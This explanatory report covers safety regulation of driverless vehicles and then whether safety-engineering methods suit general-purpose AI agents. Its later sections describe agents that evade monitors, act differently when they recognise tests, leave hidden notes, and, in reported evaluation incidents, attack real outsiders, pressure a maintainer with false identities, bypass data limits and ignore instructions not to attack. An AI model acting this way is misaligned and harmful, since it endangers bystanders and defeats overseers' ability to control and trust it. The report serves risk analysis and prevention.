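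Risk assessment is hardest for small firms to afford, because much of the work costs the same whatever the size of the fleet. To take invented figures, a basic safety team that costs £600,000 a year would use 2% of a £30 million annual budget but 30% of a £2 million one. A small firm can share an outside assessor with others, buy components that come with their own safety arguments, or start with a slow vehicle on a closed site, which leaves fewer hazards to analyse. It shouldn't skip the analysis, because its vehicles can be as dangerous to pedestrians as a large firm's.

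Commercial pressure is harder to manage, because it can undermine every other part of the system. A safety manager who reports to the head of product may hesitate to block a launch that the head of product has promised to investors. A separate reporting line to the board helps, as does a rule that anyone who overrules the safety manager must explain why in a signed statement. The company also needs to protect people who raise concerns and tell them what it did about each concern.

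### Evidence on what works

Investigators often recommend safety management systems after accidents, but evidence that these systems prevent accidents is limited. In 2007, Robson and colleagues reviewed studies of workplace systems. Most results were favourable, but the studies were too few and too weak for the reviewers to recommend for or against them. A 2012 review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau also found few good studies and did not establish which elements mattered most, though management commitment and good communication did affect people's attitudes to safety. There are too few driverless-car companies to compare the crash rates of those with and without a good system.

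The case for individual elements is stronger, because investigators can trace what happened when they were missing. Regular checks of Uber's recordings could have exposed inattentive operators, and a second operator might have noticed Herzberg. But these judgements were made after the event, and nobody knows how many companies with equally weak systems avoided accidents by luck.

A company can at least check whether its risk assessment process has any effect by tracking how long serious hazards stay open, how quickly staff get answers to their concerns, and how often a review changes or stops a release. If one weekly release in 20 should be stopped, a year without a single stop has only about a 7% chance of happening by luck, so a safety manager who has never stopped a release may not have the power to do so in practice.

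## What do regulators require before and after deployment?

If nobody inside a company can stop a release, only an outside authority can. Authorities control products in three main ways, which differ in who must prove what.

Under *type approval*, the EU's system, an authority must check and certify a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell the vehicle (European Commission, 2026). Under *self-certification*, the American system, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal standards and starts selling it. The regulator can investigate later and force a recall. An *operating permit* allows a particular use in a particular place. Waymo needs one in California, as do drone operators under SORA.

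| | Type approval | Self-certification | Operating permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove what | The manufacturer, that the design is safe enough | The regulator, that a vehicle breaks a standard or has a safety defect | The operator, that this use is safe enough here |
| If the evidence is unclear | The vehicle stays off the market | The vehicle stays on the road | The operation doesn't start |
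| Main weakness | The authority may approve a design that fails in a place it didn't consider | People may get hurt before the regulator has a case | Each city or state repeats the work and may reach a different answer |

Who bears the burden of proof matters a great deal when deaths are rare. As the mileage calculation showed, a manufacturer would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its car is no deadlier than American drivers. If a car killed people at twice the human rate, a regulator would need about 830 million miles of data for an 80% chance of proving that it was deadlier, and the car would kill about 18 people in that distance. Regulators therefore usually look for specific defects, which take far fewer events to establish.

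### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules (WP.29) adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explains that countries voted on the same requirements twice because the countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties. A manufacturer that gets approval in one of those countries can sell the vehicle in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. The 1998 agreement has no mutual recognition.

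Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft, describes four main duties for manufacturers:

- They must run a safety management system that covers development, production and use, with regular internal and external audits.
- They must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible and where their limits lie. The authority can ask for demonstrations or more tests.
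- They must present a safety case which argues that the system is free from unreasonable risk within its operational design domain.
- They must monitor vehicles in service, investigate and report safety-relevant events to the authorities, and use what they learn to update the hazard analysis. Each vehicle also has to record safety data.

For the hospital shuttle, an authority would check who is responsible for each hazard, compare the simulated braking with track tests, and review the claim that nobody on the path moves faster than 2 m/s. If a scooter rider later had a near miss with the shuttle, the manufacturer would have to investigate the incident and correct that claim.

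### What the rules leave unquantified

The UN rules set no maximum crash rate, detection distance or test mileage. Sidley notes that the draft has no quantitative performance requirements, and quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

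The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, and manufacturers may choose how to apply it. British wording submitted to UNECE in May 2026 would also require them to allow for national differences.

The rules are more exact about data. An amendment proposed in May 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026) would require vehicles to store camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. This would help investigators reconstruct a crash, but it wouldn't set a maximum acceptable number of crashes.

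Because the draft rules set no numerical limits, a lot depends on the authority that judges the safety case. Switzerland asked whether the draft's provision on the competence of authorities also applied to countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere, and Britain answered that it applied only to the country granting the approval. A manufacturer could therefore apply wherever it expected the easiest assessment, and the other countries would have to accept the result. The guidance document explains the requirements with examples, which should make assessments more consistent, but it can't add numerical limits to the rules.

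### When the rules take effect

News reports differ on when the rules come into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put it "roughly one month" after the vote, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July 2026. The Straits Times quoted a UN official who expected January 2027.

Regulation 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's 62 parties object. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the parties on 30 July 2026, which started a six-month period for objections. Stopping the regulation would take 13 objections, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. The July date probably comes from confusing the start of the objection period with its end.

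Global Technical Regulation 26 has no comparable date because, although the vote established it, it doesn't apply in a country until that country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start that process and must notify WP.29 in writing if it can't adopt the text. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt it.

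### Proposals for the next version

Governments were already proposing changes when a UN working group met in Sydney in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summaries of their papers. The European Commission wants manufacturers to track leading indicators as well as crashes, and to prepare the recovery plan mentioned earlier for fleet-level failures. It also wants measurable criteria for which events manufacturers must report, and a clear process that leads from each finding to corrective action and a review of the approval. That process may matter most, because reporting improves safety only if someone is required to act on the reports.

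Britain asked what a car should do when it expects remote support and doesn't get it, as happened to some of Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut. It also listed drafting mistakes, such as a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence" and requirements with no matching assessment method. An authority could overlook such a requirement or invent its own way to check it.

Japan's paper concerns *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model does all of the driving, from perception to decision. These systems adapt flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps. But engineers can't easily see why the model acted a certain way, reproduce a mistake or find the cause of a crash. If the model has no separate perception part, they also can't set requirements for perception alone, such as recognising a pedestrian within half a second. Japan proposes to identify the problems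 first, then discuss possible requirements, and only then amend the text, so specific rules for these systems probably won't come soon.

### The European Union

The EU has had its own approval rules since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 covers only three uses: driving within a predefined area, driving along a predefined route between fixed points, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer must submit a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks, along with its acceptance criteria, its choice of scenarios and its test results.

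Unlike the UN rules, the regulation includes an indicative numerical limit. A technical annex gives it as one death per 10 million hours of operation, or one per 250 million miles at an average of 25 mph. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Many will need to, because showing with 95% confidence that a car meets the suggested limit would take about 750 million miles without a death.

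The EU's small-series scheme also limits new registrations of these vehicles to 1,500 a year for each type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) is a step towards lifting that limit for valet parking, the simplest of the three uses. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the Commission plans to allow unlimited series for other automated vehicles too, with regulatory sandboxes and driving corridors from 2026.

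The new parking rules are much more specific than the UN ones. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid every collision with people or objects that cut in, cross or stand in its path. Testers place an object in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, and the authority sets the pass/fail criteria. The rules can be this exact because car parks are small and traffic in them is slow. They still have a gap, because the manufacturer specifies the smallest road user its system can detect, and the tests use an object of that size. If the system misses crawling toddlers, the manufacturer could specify a taller child, and the authority would have to notice and ask for more.

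Approval also doesn't determine where a car may drive. The European Commission left traffic rules and the safety of local transport services to member states. Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, concludes that Sweden needs its own rules on traffic, liability and use, partly because authorities and companies are unsure who is responsible for what. A European operator may therefore need both an approved vehicle and national permission to use it.

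### The United States

American federal safety standards must be objective, with tests that a manufacturer can repeat. No such standard yet covers how an automated system drives. Manufacturers therefore certify a car's brakes and lights, but not its ability to recognise pedestrians. In March 2026, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the agency has a three-year, $5 million partnership with an industry standards group to help develop them.

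If a vehicle doesn't meet an existing standard, for example because it has no driver's controls, the manufacturer needs an exemption and has to justify it, such as by showing that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new kind of exemption. The agency used to set any conditions once, for the vehicle's whole life. It can now attach an *operational authorisation*, much like an operating permit, that covers what the system can currently do, and change it as the technology develops or safety problems appear.

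In July 2026, NHTSA allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years under this arrangement. Zoox needs the exemption because its vehicles have no steering wheel. Waymo's converted cars have one, so Zoox is under closer federal supervision than Waymo even though software drives both fleets.

After release, companies have to report certain crashes to NHTSA. The agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025, and another 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up on such reports had contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls. NHTSA publishes the reports, which is a strength of the American system, but it doesn't collect the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

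Some problems don't fit this system well. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. Fischer reports that cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. The agency called this a functional insufficiency, a term from ISO 21448, but it set no standard and only asked developers to bring solutions to a meeting. A bill in Congress would require companies to answer a hotline within 30 seconds and to comply within two minutes with orders to keep cars out of an area.

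At the end of July, NHTSA opened a public docket for its first new guidance since 2017 (*Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment of Automated Driving*). It will publish draft chapters one at a time and take comments until at least 31 July 2027. The 15 possible topics include safety cases, safety management, remote assistance and road works. They overlap heavily with the UN rules, but the guidance will be voluntary.

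States fill part of the gap with permits. The US transport secretary has asked Congress to require safety management systems and to create a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. A single national system would spare companies a lot of repeated work. But if Congress removed state permits before NHTSA had a performance standard, a car with a steering wheel could enter service without any authority having assessed how it drives.

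### China

In August 2026, China announced its first mandatory national standard for vehicles at Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions but needs a person to take over when asked, while a Level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over within its operating limits. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires the system to be as safe as a "qualified and attentive" human driver. A Level 3 car must monitor whether the driver can take over, and carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond.

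China's representative told the UN working party that China's national rules build on the global draft but add more detailed provisions. If those provisions include test limits, China's experience could show other countries whether fixed limits identify unsafe cars better than a safety case does.

### Machinery, other AI systems and weapons

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers products such as factory robots and autonomous farm machines. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from changes in the machine's behaviour after sale. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, so an owner who retrains a robot for a new job may have to repeat the assessment.

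The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management process throughout the system's life and update it regularly. Lawmakers postponed this duty in 2026. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act largely excludes road vehicles, leaving them to vehicle approval law.

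The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 calls for senior officials to review autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, including certain defensive weapons that a person supervises, and the department can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The first review lets officials reject a concept before much money is spent on it, which the vehicle rules don't provide for. But the department reviews weapons it wants for itself, so the process is less independent than approval by an outside authority.

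### Is the public part of an experiment?

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that European approval never resolves the uncertainty about how autonomous cars will behave. Much of their behaviour emerges from encounters on open roads, and nobody can fully inspect it or reproduce it in a laboratory. Regulators have responded by restricting where the cars may drive, testing the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts, and relying more on road tests and monitoring after sale. In Eriksson's view, this last change "dissolves the boundary between testing and deployment" and makes the public subjects of a continuing experiment.

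Regulators can reply that flexible rules are safer. A fixed test suits the technology its writers know, and manufacturers can tune a car to pass it. NHTSA similarly argues that fixed conditions on exemptions can't keep up with changing software. Siddartha Khastgir, an engineer quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomes the UN rules as technology-neutral and a way to prevent conflicting national approaches. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind them, insisted that the regulation "is not a compromise on safety".

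Eriksson is right about the uncertainty. Even a much stricter approval process would leave some, unless it kept the cars off public roads until they had driven hundreds of millions of miles elsewhere. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, likewise describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not final proof that the technology works. But this uncertainty doesn't show that the cars should stay off the road. Pedestrians never agreed to share the street with human drivers either, and if automated cars are safer, delaying them also leads to deaths.

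The stronger part of the criticism concerns how regulators run the experiment. A medical trial limits how many people it exposes, has rules for stopping early and reports its results. The EU's cap on the number of cars limits exposure. If 1,500 cars each drove 40,000 miles a year, they would cover 60 million miles and, at the death rate of American human drivers, kill fewer than one person a year on average. But they would need more than four and a half years to complete the 275-million-mile test, so the cap also slows learning. The UN rules require monitoring, but set no common crash rate at which an authority must suspend an approval. The reports they require go to the authorities, so the public may not see the results.

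Evidence from the next few years could settle much of this disagreement. One useful measure is how long a company takes to restrict its fleet after the first dangerous event. If monitoring usually finds faults from near misses and companies restrict their cars within days, approval under uncertainty is defensible. If faults usually last for weeks, as Waymo's school-bus fault did, or come to light only through injuries, the authority should demand more before release. Avenoso (2026), head of the European Transport Safety Council, argues in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that Europe's systems for investigation and public accountability have already fallen behind the software in cars that still have a driver.

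Regulators could also test their judgement by giving several authorities the same safety case with a few serious flaws planted in it. If most of them found the flaws and reached the same decision, numerical limits would be less necessary. If their decisions varied widely, mutual recognition would let the most lenient authority decide for the others, and common pass/fail limits would be worth the loss of flexibility.

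## Do these methods work for general-purpose AI agents?

Safety engineering methods work fairly well for the people, permissions and procedures around the language model in a general-purpose AI agent, but much less well for the model itself. Unlike a driverless car, such an agent has no fixed purpose. The same model, connected to different tools, can answer a dentist's email, repair a company's database or run experiments in an AI laboratory.

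### What differs from a car or a robot

An agent has no natural operational design domain (ODD). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review led from Oxford, discusses *frontier* models, the most capable general-purpose models. Such a model's capabilities depend on its instructions, its tools and the software around it, and other companies adapt it for uses its developer never planned. A business can still set limits for one deployment. An agent that can only read a calendar and suggest meeting times has something close to an ODD, because its permissions stay the same whatever anyone asks it to do.

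Developers also discover much of what a model can do only by testing it after training, whereas a carmaker chooses a car's top speed before building it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests of a model give only a lower bound on its abilities. Solving a task shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails might still succeed with better instructions, more computing time or another tool.

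An agent causes harm through software and people, for example by running a command or persuading someone to run it, and its user may intend the harm. ISO 21448 leaves out cyberattacks and deliberate attempts to trick the system, but deliberate misuse is a central hazard for a general-purpose model. An agent can also keep trying, so a fault tree that assumes a single attempt underestimates the risk. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of harmful code changes and each review is independent. A fault that produces one harmful change has a 5% chance of getting past them, but an agent that submits 20 variations has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

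A model may also behave differently during a test if it recognises it as one. Suppose an agent oversteps its instructions in 1% of real tasks, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises nine tests in ten. In 1,000 test tasks, it would fail to recognise 100. The testers would see one violation on average instead of ten, and would have a 37% chance of seeing none. Cars have also behaved differently during tests, but only when engineers programmed them to, as Volkswagen's engineers did for emissions tests.

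Most steps of the assessment cycle carry over to general-purpose agents in some form. A developer can list the losses it wants to prevent, work out who controls what, give each hazard an owner, write a safety case and investigate incidents. But agents have no agreed benchmark like the competent and careful driver, no exposure scale like the one in ISO 26262, and no equivalent of mileage for estimating how often rare disasters will happen.

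### Abilities in place of risks

Older industries state acceptable risk as the probability of a particular harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Frontier developers mostly use *capability thresholds* instead. When a model reaches a certain level of ability, for instance at cyberattacks or AI research, the developer has to add safeguards.

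A capability threshold is easier to test than a probability, but it covers only part of the risk. Suppose one model finds 60% of the security flaws in a test but runs on an isolated computer, while another finds 20% and has access to a million people's accounts. The threshold would require stricter safeguards for the isolated model, although the other one could do more damage.

Many developers also judge *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds compared with some baseline. The French GAMAB rule is similar, but AI developers choose different baselines, including their own previous model and competitors' models. If a developer allows each release to be 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases can each pass while raising the risk to 2.6 times the original. Ziosi and colleagues warn that overall risk could creep up unnoticed in this way.

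They also report little evidence on whether safeguards work, because many are new, and note that incident databases may mostly record incidents that attract publicity. Capability thresholds are a reasonable trigger for a closer assessment, but a developer that checks only whether a system has crossed one hasn't yet asked who could get hurt and how.

### STPA inside an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but describe no systematic method. Mylius tried STPA, the method applied earlier to the depot van, on an agent that does research inside an AI company. The scenario comes from a safety case sketch by Korbak and colleagues, in which the company can't rule out that the agent is working against it.

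The agent can read and change the company's code and use a web browser. A weaker model that the company trusts and a second copy of the agent rate how suspicious the agent's work is. Other software sends suspicious work to a human auditor and resets the agent's memory, and a security team can shut the whole system down. Mylius started from a list of 18 hazards, focused on the hazard that the agent sends secret data outside the company, and traced four unsafe actions back to their causes. The remedies in the last column are suggestions based on those causes.

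| Unsafe action | Possible cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The security team shuts the agent down too late | Managers want to finish an urgent project, and security staff can't overrule them | Let the security team act alone |
| The memory reset doesn't work | A bug leaves some memory intact, and nothing checks the result | Test the agent's memory after each reset |
| The auditor approves harmful work | The agent has persuaded the auditor, and nobody checks the decision | Rotate auditors and add a second reviewer |
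| The agent keeps notes in ordinary files | Checks on file access miss a pattern of many small changes | Allow access only to files that the task needs |

Korbak and colleagues didn't intend their sketch to be complete, so it isn't surprising that Mylius found more causes. Nobody analysed the same system with another method for comparison, and a good security engineer might have thought of the bug and the files without STPA. The late shutdown is the strongest example in STPA's favour, because no test of the model could reveal that the security team lacks authority. The manager who warned Uber's executives five days before the Tempe crash also lacked authority.

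The analysis describes an imagined company, covers only the period after the agent goes into use, and takes its hazards from an existing list. Mylius recommends that a real developer have one or two people try the method on one threat. When Google did something similar for the reliability of its services, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents.

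### Loss of control

Researchers don't agree on what *loss of control* means. Some reserve the term for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others include temporary departures from intended behaviour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covered part of the subject in a 2025 pilot risk report. The company argued that its models as of that summer posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

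In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the changes that AI makes to a developer's systems in time to prevent serious harm. Timing is a large part of the problem. One control they examine is monitoring with a 30-minute delay. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions before anyone knew about the first.

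Researchers used public documents to reconstruct who controls what at a typical AI developer, and looked for gaps. They found nobody named as responsible for four tasks, including assessing catastrophic risks and pausing or restricting a model. They also found no role with the power to narrow a model's use, although one role could widen it. Companies don't publish everything, so the missing roles and powers may exist without appearing in the documents. If they do exist, a company could close most of the gaps by publishing a few job titles.

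Carlucci and colleagues don't attempt a numerical estimate. Nobody has broken loss of control down into measurable steps, and there have been no catastrophic cases from which to calculate a rate.

### From before training to after release

An AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company developing it, because staff use it on the company's own systems and thieves may try to copy it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development. The assessment therefore has to start earlier than it would for a car, which does little harm before somebody drives it, and needs a separate stage for internal use.

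| Stage | Question for the assessment | Example from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Can the company protect and control the model it is about to create? | A delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment |
| During training | Is the model getting round its limits or reaching outside systems? | A search of training records for unexpected internet access |
| Before internal use | What could the model do with staff permissions? | A 24-hour review, and a 14-day wait before some research |
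| Before release | Is the residual risk acceptable with these safeguards and these users? | A *system card*, which reports test results, with each model |
| After release | Do the earlier conclusions still hold? | A risk report every three to six months |

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the *pretraining* of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training. The company delayed it mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as intended) and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

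Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but wants a much longer slowdown under an international agreement. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is a serious objection if the aim is to slow the whole field. As a step in risk assessment, though, the delay should be judged by whether Anthropic has written down the conditions for starting training. Without them, the delay could end in January with the work unfinished.

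The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before letting a new model work more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, during monitored internal use.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make models more capable. Suppose 100 copies of a model run without a break, and a serious violation happens on average once in 10,000 hours of work. The company would have a 21% chance of seeing at least one violation in a day and a 97% chance in 14 days. The longer wait would help this much only if the company spent it watching the model do realistic work.

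Before release, somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Anthropic weighed the overall risks and benefits in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Waymo's Safety Board makes a similar judgement, but Waymo can compare its crash rates with those of human drivers, while Anthropic has no such figures for a catastrophe.

### A test can harm people too

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in ten of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the test. In the worst case, the agent tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used false identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

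Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten runs with violations came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. The tenth came from an OpenAI model. The other five models had none, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model as likely to commit a violation as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of completing nine runs without one, so a clean record for any one of these models is weak evidence that it is less likely to do so.

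AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what the models could do at their best. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Mistakes in some task instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. General network monitoring raised the alarm up to three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

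The incident also supports part of Mylius's analysis, since two of the four scenarios had close real-world counterparts within a year. One agent left instructions online that later agents found and used, much like the notes in ordinary files in one scenario. The pressure on the maintainer resembles the attempt to persuade an auditor in another.

Anthropic found similar problems in its own testing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The models were told in their test instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic missed one of the cases, from January 2026, in its first search. It then searched about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked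 suspicious, but found no other cases as serious.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic considers the impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police were more concerned about one of these cases, a false tip about unsolved murders, because Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

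ISO/IEC's order of treatments, which puts safer design first and instructions last, fits the results of these tests well. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the crucial moment in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack every time, although it usually answered correctly when they asked it separately whether an attack would do harm. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

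The instruction clearly helped, but a failure rate of 12% (the small sample is compatible with anything from 3% to 31%) is far too high for a main safeguard. Because an agent's actions can differ from its answers, a developer also can't check its conduct by asking it what it would do. Cutting the connection to outsiders protects them whatever the model does. AISI (2026) now takes this view and says that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

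However, isolation makes tests less realistic, so a model is more likely to recognise them as tests. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it showed too much awareness of the simulation for them to trust the results. In July, by contrast, Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated. Järviniemi's team therefore advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice is sound, because it would have been wrong to dismiss the July behaviour on those grounds.

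AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing once it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic has added software that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Waymo analyses the hazards of its track sessions before anyone drives, and a team testing an agent could do the same by answering a few questions:

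- Which real people and systems can the agent reach?
- Which safeguards are off, and what replaces them?
- Can the agent complete the task within the rules?
- Who is watching, and how quickly can they stop it?
- What has changed since somebody last accepted these risks?

The last question would have caught AISI's outdated decision about internet access.

### Duties on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. A similar Illinois law, which also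 takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers how developers should evaluate and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. Carlucci and colleagues point out that neither the code nor SB 53 defines loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight.

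The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the audits must check.

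These duties mostly concern documents, incident reports and audits. None of them requires an authority's consent before release, as type approval does for cars. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so outside testing can also depend on goodwill. Amodei wants legislation to go further. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists five proposed principles, including compulsory risk assessments and outside evaluators who work inside the company with employee-like access. Such evaluators could check whether the roles that Carlucci and colleagues noticed were missing are also missing in practice.

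### How much to borrow from safety engineering

The July incident is a good argument for borrowing methods from other industries, because preventing it didn't require a theory of language models. An outdated risk decision, mistakes in the instructions and slow monitoring would also endanger people in a chemical plant, where engineers have decades of practice at finding such problems.

Critics can reply that the hardest part of the problem is inside the model, where the older methods offer little. Engineers can use STPA to show that a monitor must detect a deceptive agent, but not to work out how to build such a monitor. A second copy of the same model is a doubtful check on the first because both could fail together, like two sensors that share a washer pump. Greenblatt (2025), whom Mylius cites, thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give a high level of assurance,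 because good enough security and protection against scheming models are so hard to achieve. A long safety case could then reassure managers more than it should, as the Nimrod's did.

The methods also take time, and developers release new models every few months. Mylius answers that a team can start with the worst hazards and reuse much of the analysis for the next model. Reusing the analysis is plausible for the procedures around the model, which change slowly, but less plausible for conclusions about what the model will do.

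Developers should adopt the parts of these methods that deal with people and access: a named owner for each hazard, someone with the power to stop a model's use, tight permissions, and a new review whenever a model becomes more capable. They should be much more cautious about adopting the numerical measures. Assigning an integrity level or a fault-tree probability would imply that someone can predict the model's behaviour far better than anyone can now.

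A developer could test the value of STPA at little expense. One team would use it to analyse a planned release while another used the company's usual workshops, and each would list possible causes of incidents without seeing the other's list. After a year, the company could check which list had included the causes of the incidents that happened.
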